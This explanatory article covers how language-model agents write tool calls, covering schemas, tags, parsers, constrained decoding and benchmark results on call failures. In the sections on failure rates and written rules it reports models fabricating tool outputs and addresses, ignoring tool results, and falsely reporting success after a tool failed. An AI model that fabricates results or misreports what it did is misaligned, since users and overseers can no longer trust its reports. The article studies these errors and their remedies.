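# Response tags, tool-use rules and call schemas for language-model agents: how they work and which errors they reduce

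## What must a language model write for a tool call to work?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. At each step, it computes how likely each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example "The capital of France is", for which a model might, besides "Paris", give 5% to "Lyon", 2% to "Marseille" and almost nothing to "banana". Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

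A language model on its own can only produce text. It cannot look up a temperature or send an email. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, where the program carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results to it. A tool is a function that the program makes available to the model, such as a weather service or a database query. A tool call is the part of the model's output that names a tool and gives its arguments. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for open models, states that "A model cannot actually call the tool itself". The word "call" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model only writes a request, which ordinary software must be able to act on.

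That last condition causes most of the difficulty. A program may fail on one missing bracket, even though a person would understand a request as loose as "check the weather in oslo pls". Response tags, written rules and schemas are all meant to make a model that generates text by probability produce the exact format the program requires.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose that a user types "What is the weather in Oslo?" into an application that has one tool, `get_weather`. Before the model generates anything, the program adds a description of the tool to the prompt. This description is the tool schema. It is usually in JSON, a plain-text notation in which curly braces enclose pairs of names and values, and it follows JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for stating which names must appear and what type each value must have. For the Oslo application it could look like this:

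```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Look up the weather in a city at this moment.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, such as Oslo, Norway"
      },
      "unit": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]
      }
    },
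    "required": ["location", "unit"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The location can be any string, but the unit must be one of two words. Both arguments are required, and the line about additional properties forbids any others. The schema contains nothing about how the weather service works. Anthropic's Claude models receive only the schema and later the result, never the code behind the tool, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Hugging Face's library can generate the schema from a Python function. It uses the function's name, its arguments, their types and the comment that documents them, but ignores the code inside. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks a detailed description above every other factor in how well a tool performs, which makes sense because the model has so little to go on.

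The model receives the schema as ordinary text. Providers that sell access to their models through an API (an interface for other people's programs) usually insert this text out of sight. Anthropic's API builds a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) containing a statement that tools are available, an explanation of the format, and the schemas. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models and adds that the schemas take up room in the prompt and that OpenAI bills for them as input tokens. With open models, the wording is visible. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, reproduces a prompt that offers the model "one or more functions" and includes their signatures and an instruction to return a JSON object for each call.

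Now the model writes. Many models begin with a reasoning trace, which is text that works towards the next step and that the program does not execute. Here it might run: "The question is about current weather, so get_weather applies. Norway uses Celsius." Then comes the call:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Oslo, Norway", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

Language models usually write tool calls in JSON, but *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares this with having the model write a short Python program.

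A line of JSON could also be part of an explanation or of the final answer, so the model has to mark it as a call. It does this with a response tag, a fixed marker that separates parts of the output. In Hugging Face's worked example, where the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes "tool_call" in angle brackets before the JSON and "/tool_call" in angle brackets after it. The model then writes an end-of-turn marker, because the next text in the conversation should come from the weather service. If the model kept writing, it could make up a plausible temperature.

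Software called a parser then finds the tags, extracts the text between them and converts it into data that the program can use. Parsers can be crude. Anthropic notes in its published prompt text that the output need not be valid XML, the tag notation it resembles, because the parser uses regular expressions (simple search patterns). Elsewhere, Anthropic advises developers that if they are writing a regular expression to extract a decision from a model's output, they should have used a tool call. The advice is sound, but part of its effect is to move the regular expression from the developer's code into Anthropic's.

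The program then runs `get_weather` with the arguments from the call. If the service returns 4°C and light rain, the program adds this result to the conversation, which now contains the schema, question, call and result, and runs the model again on all of it. The model then writes "It is 4°C in Oslo, with light rain". Because this text contains no call, the program shows it to the user and stops.

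In Anthropic's API, the program checks the `stop_reason` field to decide whether to continue the loop. If the value is "tool_use", the program runs the tools and sends back the results. Any other value ends the loop, whether the model has finished its answer, refused, or reached the output length limit. A request to compare the weather in Oslo and Bergen and email the result to a colleague would take more than one pass through the loop, and the two weather calls might arrive in a single response. Because one response can contain several calls, OpenAI gives each call an identifier so that the program can match it to its result.

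For the Oslo call to work, the model had to put the tags where the parser looks for them, write valid JSON, name an existing tool, supply every required argument with a permitted type, and stop. Software can check all of this without any information about weather or geography. Whether the arguments are the right ones is harder to check. The user never mentioned Norway or Celsius; the model filled them in, as the model in Hugging Face's example filled in France. A call for "Oslo, Minnesota", which is also a real place, would satisfy the schema too.

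### Asking, training and enforcing

Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, train the model to produce it, or enforce it while the model generates.

The easiest method is to ask for the format in the prompt, because this needs no support from the model's developer. The application developer describes the tools and the format in plain words, perhaps with an example or two. Anthropic's first method worked like this, with the functions defined inside the prompt, and *Legacy tool use* warns that it may perform worse with Claude 3 than the format that replaced it. An instruction makes the right tokens more probable but doesn't rule out the wrong ones, so, as Roitman notes, no prompt guarantees full compliance. Roitman also lists format drift as a common failure of prompting, in which the output starts in the right format but departs from it as the generation gets longer.

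A model's developer can change its output probabilities by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on selected examples, in this case conversations that contain tools and correct calls. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this data looks much like other training data for chat models, except that a system prompt lists the available tools. The effect of the training can depend on a schema's exact wording. Anthropic publishes schemas for common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, on which it has optimized Claude over thousands of successful runs. It states that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools, but gives no figures for the difference.

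Training leaves every model family with its own conventions for tool calls. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* criticizes the inconsistency in tool definitions, which some providers expect as JSON schemas and others as Python function headers. Models also differ in their control tokens, the special markers that show where a message begins and ends. A parser that searches for Llama's tag won't recognize a correct call in Mistral's format. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, the manual for a system that serves models to users, lists separate parsers for the Mistral, Llama 3, Phi-4 and Jamba formats, among others, and recommends a model-specific parser over the default one for production use.

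OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, for example, writes its reasoning in one marked channel and its tool call in another, with the function's name in the header and the JSON arguments after it. OpenAI calls this format harmony and warns that the model will not work correctly without it. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a user pointed out that the template for past conversations deviated slightly from the format, printing the bare word "json" where the model itself would write a special marker. Formats also differ between programs. OpenAI's API represents a call's arguments as a string of JSON text, whereas Hugging Face's library expects a data structure, and Hugging Face warns that mixing them up can cause errors or odd behavior from the model.

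Enforcement relies on constrained decoding, in which software blocks any next token that would break a given grammar or schema. In the Oslo call, once the model has written "unit", it can only complete the value as "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Providers offer this as a setting for tool arguments, often called strict mode.

The levels can be combined, and most systems that enforce a schema also train the model to follow it and describe it in the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) allows a rough comparison of two levels. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, training brought gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to 93%, and adding constrained decoding brought it to 100%. These scores measure only whether the output matches the schema, so the call for Minnesota would pass.

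### From ReAct to enforced schemas

Language models were calling tools in a loop before the calls were written in JSON. In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation, all in plain text. They solved a few tasks by hand and put them in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without training it for this. They used six examples for questions that require several Wikipedia passages and three for claims to verify. The model could write three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. The program ran each search or lookup and returned the text it found as the observation.

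ReAct treats a reasoning trace as a kind of action. Let *A* be the set of actions that do something in the outside world, and *L* the set of all possible pieces of language. ReAct expands the agent's options from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*. An action from *L* is called a thought, or reasoning trace. It changes nothing outside and returns no observation. It only extends the context, the text so far, from *c* to (*c*, thought), so it can help only by influencing later tokens. In the Oslo example, the thought "Norway uses Celsius" helps by making "celsius" a more probable value when the model reaches the unit.

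Examples in a prompt were enough for the largest model but not for smaller ones. On the multi-passage questions, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct did worst of four prompting methods with the versions of PaLM that had 8 billion and 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After they fine-tuned those versions on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one. This is early evidence that training can help where examples in a prompt are not enough, but the scores count correct answers, so they do not show how much of the gain came from keeping to the format and how much from better reasoning or searching.

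On June 13, 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of its commercial models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON that fits the function's signature. In one example, the model turns a question about the weather in Boston into a call with a location and a unit. Willison described the feature as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" in *OpenAI*, a blog post from the same day.

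Later that year OpenAI added a JSON mode, which made valid JSON more likely but did not make it follow a particular schema. On August 6, 2024, OpenAI released Structured Outputs, which enforces the developer's own schema, and credited open-source libraries such as Outlines, Guidance and jsonformer as inspiration. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced a public beta of schema enforcement for both JSON answers and tool calls on November 14, 2025, and Anthropic made the feature generally available on February 4, 2026. OpenAI's current guide recommends always turning on strict mode.

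## How do tool calls go wrong, and how often?

A schema check misses most tool-call failures, such as the request for Oslo, Minnesota. The table lists nine kinds of failure, with examples from the Oslo application. Where an example requires a choice between tools, it adds a second tool, `get_climate`, which returns long-term averages.

| Failure | Example | Could a schema detect it? |
|---|---|---|
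| Format drift | After twenty correct calls, the model writes "Now calling get_weather for Oslo" as an ordinary sentence. | Not by itself. The parser finds no call to check. |
| Malformed call | The call has no closing brace, or gives the unit as "kelvin". | Yes, although the missing brace already stops the JSON parser. |
| Invented tool | The model calls `get_forecast`, which the program never offered. | Yes, if the program compares the name with its list of tools. |
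| Wrong tool | The model calls `get_climate` and reports the average for the month. | No |
| Wrong arguments | The model asks for "Oslo, Minnesota". | No |
| Unneeded call | The user asks what "sleet" means, and the model calls `get_weather`. | No |
| Skipped call | The model answers "About 5°C" from memory. | No |
| Ignored or fabricated result | The service returns 4°C and light rain. The model answers 9°C, or adds a wind speed of its own. | No |
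| Runaway loop | The model requests the Oslo weather forty times with the same arguments. | No. Every call is valid. |

A valid but wrong call satisfies the schema but names the wrong tool or carries the wrong argument values. For the errors in the last four rows, the call itself may be correct, or there may be no call.

The kinds of failure also overlap. If the model writes its call as an ordinary sentence, no tool runs, and from the outside this looks the same as a skipped call. Published failure rates therefore depend on how each study classifies such cases.

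### Comparing a call with accepted answers

A tester has to know the right call to detect one that is valid but wrong. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark that includes an answer key and is now the usual standard for tool calls. Software parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which stores the function's name and each argument separately, and compares these parts with the key. Most of the single-call tests don't run the tools, so the benchmark can cover thousands of functions. *Notation Matters* (2026) calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses because no language model judges the answers.

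According to *UniACE* (2026), which restates the rules for its own evaluation, the names of the function and its arguments must match the key exactly, including capital letters. The key can list several accepted values for an argument. For example, it might accept "Oslo" and "Oslo, Norway" as the location but only "celsius" as the unit. *Switchcraft* (2026) points out a weakness in the checker, which always treats the outermost list in the key as a set of alternatives. If the right argument is itself a list, such as Oslo and Bergen together, a key written as that plain list makes the checker look for one city or the other.

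Some of the tests offer only tools that don't fit the request, and the model passes by calling none of them. For conversations of several turns, the benchmark uses simulated systems. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running version 3 of the benchmark, describes one check that the system ends each turn in the expected state and another that the model made the minimum set of necessary calls. Extra calls are allowed, but a turn of more than 20 steps counts as a failure, so a runaway loop lowers the score but isn't reported as a separate type of error.

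Scores for these abilities differ widely when measured separately. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested three small open models on version 4, with 40 items of each kind in each of five runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always wrote calls in a valid format, but only 55.5% and 54.5% of their calls matched the answer key. Qwen3-8B used a valid format in 84.5% of cases and matched the key in 52.0%. On requests that no offered tool could serve, Qwen3-8B abstained 91.5% of the time and Llama 79.0%, but Mistral abstained only 46.0% of the time, so it made a needless call on more than half of them.

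Malformed output was also the rarest error in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), which compares three models fine-tuned on different collections of artificial examples. The 200 tasks required several calls and a choice between tools. At most 2% of outputs failed to parse. Between 5.5% and 36% contained the wrong number of calls, usually too few, and another 7% to 10% had the right number but a wrong name or value. The models made needless calls because the request and the tool had words in common. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas.

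A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full records of 200 Berkeley tasks attempted by one model, MiniMax-M2.7. The experts disagreed with 40 of the official verdicts (20%). Some of the recorded failures were real omissions, but others were due to punctuation or to details of the simulated system that were irrelevant to the request. The 20% is not a general error rate for the leaderboard, because Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one model and propose a rival benchmark. It is still a good reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between models.

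Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. The same audit ran LiveMCPBench, which relies on such a judge, 23 times with the same agent and settings, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the agent, whose behavior varies between runs, but the judge also writes new grading criteria on every run.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

Checking only the call doesn't show whether the model should have called a tool at all, or what it did with the result. *ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early diagnostic for the first question. Its 700 test cases include tasks for which a necessary tool is missing or too limited. A model has to judge whether the task is solvable, plan a solution, and identify the missing tool. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 37.0. The main source of error was judging whether the task was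 solvable. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on 1,749 examples with vague requests or unavailable tools. Every model tested except Claude struggled to notice what was missing.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how tool calls go wrong, and how often, with 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 where the training data suggests about $180. If the tool returned the familiar value, nobody could tell whether the model had read the result or ignored it. The other 250 tasks are controls. They come with the same tools but require only general knowledge, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, so the model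 should answer without calling a tool.

In each task, the model first decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the program inserts the prepared result, turns tool use off, and has the model write its answer. A rule-based program and two language models then each label the record, and the majority label is final. Soni distinguishes four failures: skipping the tool, ignoring its result, fabricating its output, and calling a tool unnecessarily.

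These are the rates, in percent, for six of the 19 models. The first four columns cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the controls.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Fabricated output | Unneeded call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
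| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 has the best score of the 19 models, and the average is 75.0%. Skipped calls are the largest group of failures for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. This group also includes refusals and calls that never ran because the model wrote them as plain text, and the instructions to the two judging models place calls to the wrong tool there too. A reasoning model that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before writing its call would also be counted there. So the 11.8% for Grok-4.3 does not measure only how often it answered from memory instead of calling the tool.

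How often models ignored a tool result varied by subject. Without the two Llama models, and by the rule-based labels alone, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests, as one possible explanation, that memorized share prices and market values compete with what the tool returns.

The two Llama models made unneeded tool calls on most controls, while the other 17 models did so on at most 1.6%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made no unneeded calls. The same model can also behave differently across tests. Llama-3.1-8B abstained 79% of the time in Verma's test but almost never in Soni's. The Berkeley test offers a tool that doesn't fit the request, whereas Soni's offers nine tools from the right field and a long prompt about when to use them. Either difference might account for the gap, so a rate of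 unneeded calls is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, got stuck repeating itself in 34 of its 1,000 runs, and in 22 when Soni sampled tokens with some randomness. Another model, glm-4-9b, never made a working call on the tasks that needed one, but some of its answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. A schema can't catch this because there is no call to check.

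Soni's tools always returned a usable value on the tasks that needed one. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a required tool fails. Under ordinary instructions, six models reported success without the necessary evidence in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be open about failures lowered this to 9.3%, and a policy that put the evidence into a fixed structure lowered it to 0.8%. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) interfered with the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the runtime environment in turn. Across seven models, interfering with the tool's output harmed performance most.

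### Rates for leading commercial models

Several of the models above are small or old. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reports failures by type for larger models on 3,000 requests in Chinese. Of these requests, 2,500 need a tool and 500 are designed to trigger a call the model shouldn't make. The rates are again in percent.

| Model | Missed call | Wrong arguments | Unneeded call | Unneeded call, easier mix |
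|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 33.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 24.3 | 20.9 | 24.2 | 13.4 |

Xu and colleagues deliberately made the test hard, which raises these error rates. They rated a tempting request as hard only if a fixed reference model got it wrong in every repeated run. When the share of easy items rises from 40% to 60%, GPT-5.4's rate of unneeded calls falls from 33.2% to 4.2%, as the last column shows. The table is therefore better evidence of which errors persist in strong models than of how often users would encounter them. For all five models, the most common wrong arguments were mistakes about time, such as passing today's date when the user asks about tomorrow.

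These rates may not carry over to newer versions of the models. Neither Soni nor Xu and colleagues give a separate rate for malformed calls or invented tools, the two failures that a schema can detect.

For those two, the software that runs the model can matter as much as the model. vLLM's post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* compares how Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performs on Moonshot's own API and on vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. On Moonshot's API, none of 1,286 calls broke the schema. On vLLM, the first attempt produced only 218 valid calls, mainly because vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. After repairs to the model's template, it made 1,325 calls, of which 318 (24%) still broke the schema. Some of them named tools from earlier in the conversation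 that the current request no longer offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM lacked for this model at the time.

Moonshot now publishes a test that other providers can use to check their installations. It covers both when the model calls a tool and whether the call fits the schema. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the reason: "Tool errors compound in agents".

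### Small rates in long runs

The compounding is easy to calculate. Suppose that each call fails with probability *p*, independently of all the others. A run of *n* calls then gets through without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and meets at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each call has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.98^50). At a failure rate of 0.2%, the chance is still about 10%.

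Real failures are not independent. If a tool has a confusing description, the model may misuse it every time. In an extreme case, one run in fifty fails at every call and the rest never fail. The average rate per call is still 2%, but only 2% of runs have a failure instead of 64%. When failures cluster like this, the formula overestimates the share of runs affected.

On the other hand, an error rate measured on single calls may be too low for the fiftieth call in a conversation. Patil and colleagues found that top models did well on single requests but worse when they had to remember context or manage a long conversation. One error can also lead to another. Kimi K2's record of past calls should have identifiers such as "functions.search:2". When the record contained a shorter form, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM's parser then discarded a call that was otherwise correct.

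An agent can also recover from a failed call and complete the task. A malformed call usually produces an error message, which the program can return to the model for another attempt. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a benchmark that allows such repairs and counts them separately from first-time successes. But if the model requests the weather in Oslo, Minnesota, when the user meant Oslo, Norway, the tool returns a temperature and no error message, so the model has no obvious reason to try again.

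## Do written rules stop models from inventing tools?

The cheapest remedy for an invented tool is a sentence that forbids it. Developers put such rules in the system prompt, next to the tool schemas. For the Oslo application, they could read:

```text
Use only the tools listed above.
If the user has not given a required argument, ask for it. Do not guess.
If no tool fits the request, say so.
```

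The first rule should prevent a call to `get_forecast`, which doesn't exist. The second covers a user who asks about the weather without naming a city, and the third covers a user who asks for train times. A program can enforce the first rule by rejecting any call to an unregistered tool, as *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes. That check can't detect when the model claims in prose to have used a tool it never called.

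### Why a rule only shifts probabilities

Like any instruction in a prompt, a written rule can't exclude the wrong tokens. The reason is the way a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The exponential is never zero, however far a rule lowers the score.

The effect of a rule against calling nonexistent tools depends on how likely the model was to make such a call without it. Suppose the model will either make the call or say it has no such tool, and the rule lowers the call's score by 2 relative to the other response. This divides the odds of the call by e², or about 7.4. A model that would have made the call 90% of the time now makes it 55% of the time, while one that would have made it 99.9% of the time still makes it 99.3% of the time.

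Models favor particular tools even before they see a list. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave six open models 300 requests with no tools listed and sampled ten outputs for each. On average, a model's most common tool name accounted for 61% to 78% of its outputs. They then offered a suitable tool with a different name and a reworded description. Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or nonexistent tool for 18% of requests where its preference had been weakest and 79% where it had been strongest. When the offered tool matched the preference, the error rate stayed at about 5% or 6%, however strong the preference was.

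Stronger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In a separate test from the same study, GPT-6.1 Sol chose wrongly for 3.9% of requests when the tools had their usual names and for 19.6% when the right tool had been given an unfamiliar name. Neither experiment tested a written rule, but a rule would have to overcome these tendencies.

### A benchmark where the right answer is to decline

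Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a written rule in *The Reasoning Trap*, a study of whether training a model to reason makes it invent more tools. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools from areas such as web search, transport, finance and healthcare. For each tool, ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests that only that tool could answer. Human reviewers removed requests that a model could partly answer from memory.

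In the no-tool test, the user names a tool, but the system prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant" and offers no tools. One user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant through a tool called `get_restaurant_address`. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, replied that it had used the tool and that the restaurant was at 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.

In the distractor test, the user describes a need without naming a tool, and the prompt offers one irrelevant tool. When a driver wanted to switch to the Highway 101 Express route, the same model called `update_calibration`, with the explanation that the vehicle's sensors should be up to date first.

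Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. A response fails if it claims that the missing tool exists, uses that tool, makes up a new one, uses the distractor, or answers the question directly. The "hallucination rate" therefore covers more than invented tools. Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and found that the vast majority agreed with human judgment, but they give no figure.

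### More reasoning, more invention

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about tools, following an existing method called ReCall. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times and training makes the more successful attempts more probable. As the reward on tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, the failure rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% on the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% on the distractor test.

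One possible explanation is that the training tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, so the model never earned a reward for declining. But failure rates on both tests also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Overfitting to tool use can't explain that result, but the model may have learned to always produce an answer, since every GSM8K problem has one.

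They then compared other pairs of models in which one reasons more than the other. Some of the reasoning models learned from the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and some have a thinking mode that the user can switch on. Failure rates are percentages.

| Model and change | No-tool test | Distractor test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
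| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking switched on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking switched on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507), thinking version | 3.4 → 29.4 | 24.0 → 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8 → 17.6 | 33.8 → 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, thinking version | 1.0 → 4.4 | 15.5 → 21.3 |

The change goes in the same direction in every row, but its size varies widely. For Qwen3-8B, the rise on the no-tool test is four more failures in 296 requests.

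To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general, Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training with the same data, reward function and settings, but without requiring a reasoning trace. The resulting model failed 41.4% of the no-tool test, compared with 90.2% for the model trained to think before acting. But it also learned the tool tasks much less well, reaching a task reward of 0.28, against 0.45 with reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether reasoning adds failures beyond those that come with learning the tool tasks well.

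A general loss of the ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the failures either. The think-then-act model's score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

Yin and colleagues also found that the mathematics training changed the models' internal representations of tool requests much more than those of mathematics problems. Using representations from the later layers, a simple classifier could tell correct responses from failures with about 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that these findings are not a full causal explanation.

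### The test of a written rule

To test a written rule, Yin and colleagues added this sentence to the think-then-act model's system prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The table shows the result and the effect of preference training, a form of fine-tuning.

| Version of the 7B model | No-tool failures (%) | Distractor failures (%) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
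| Before reasoning training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After reasoning training | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With the written rule | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

On the no-tool test, the rule prevented eight failures out of 267. Yin and colleagues conclude that the behavior is too ingrained for a simple prompt to correct. This is plausible for the model they tested, but they tried only one wording on one small model, and training had already made that model fail almost every time.

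The rest of the prompt may also have worked against the rule. The printed example first tells the model that it has access to a set of tools, then gives an empty list of functions, explains how to write a call, and ends with the prohibition. The original no-tool prompt contained none of this. If the no-tool test used the longer prompt, the 2.7-point drop combines the effects of the rule and a page of instructions about calling tools.

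The wording of a user's request can also lead a model to invent a tool. "Please call the transfer_money function" suggests that the function exists, but a simple request for train times doesn't suggest that any particular tool does. The no-tool result may therefore not apply to ordinary requests.

Preference training worked better than the rule, but it also made the model worse at its tasks. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same request. When the tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the rejected one made up a result. When the tool was available, the preferred response called it and the rejected one refused. Let *m* be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and *m*₀ the same difference in a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For each pair, DPO minimizes

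−log σ(β(*m* − *m*₀)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred response more than the copy does. Like a rule, this only shifts probabilities, but it shifts them in the model's weights and over many examples.

One training run isn't enough to establish Yin and colleagues' claim that the loss of task reward is unavoidable. Even with that loss, the model earned more reward than it did before the reasoning training, although it failed more often on both tests.

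### Newer models

Some newer models make so few errors on the no-tool test that a rule can correct little. With thinking off and no rule in the prompt, Qwen3-8B failed only 4.1% of that test. It still failed 36.2% of the distractor test, so an irrelevant tool seems more likely than an empty list to prompt a mistaken call.

Written instructions can also have a much larger effect than the 2.7 points above. The instruction in *Failure-Transparent Agents* more than halved unsupported reports of success, but it covered existing tools that had failed, so the result doesn't show how well a ban on invented tools would work.

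*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 17 models decline when they should. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether a tool is available. The table shows how often six of the models declined or asked a question in the version that called for it, counting only pairs in which the model completed the other version.

| Model | Necessary tool missing (%) | Necessary information missing (%) |
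|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

Each column is based on fewer than 40 pairs, so one pair can move a rate by about three points or more. The failures include workarounds with real tools as well as calls to invented ones. Even so, the best models declined every time a necessary tool was missing, but often guessed when the user had left something out. For these models, the rule about missing arguments can probably prevent more errors than the rule about unlisted tools.

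### Relign: giving the model a way out

A ban on inventing tools doesn't specify what the model should do instead. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a training method called Relign, which adds actions for cases where no call would be right. The model can request different tools, or stop and ask the user a question. Relign ranks correct calls highest, then these actions, then faulty calls.

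The training has two stages. The first uses 10,000 example tasks, of which 4,000 are unchanged. In another 3,000, irrelevant tools replace the right ones, and the model learns to ask for different tools. In the last 3,000, the request lacks a necessary argument, and the model learns to ask the user for it. In the second stage, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and GPT-4o sorts its actions into correct, faulty and deferring. DPO then trains the model on pairs of actions ranked in the order above.

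Xu and colleagues tested the models on 958 tasks: 348 solvable ones, 262 with a missing argument and 348 with unsuitable tools. They count a call as faulty if it uses an irrelevant or nonexistent tool, repeats an earlier call, breaks the schema or contains made-up values. A model could avoid all faulty calls by never calling a tool, so they also report a reliable pass rate, which is the share of tasks passed minus the share whose results depend on faulty calls.

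| Model | Faulty calls (%) | Reliable pass rate (%) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 → 14.6 | 65.3 → 77.2 | 2.2 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 → 17.6 | 65.1 → 73.0 | 2.4 → 1.7 |
| ToolLLaMA-7B | 56.5 → 18.3 | 62.5 → 69.1 | 3.7 → 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, without Relign | 8.3 | 74.8 | 1.4 |

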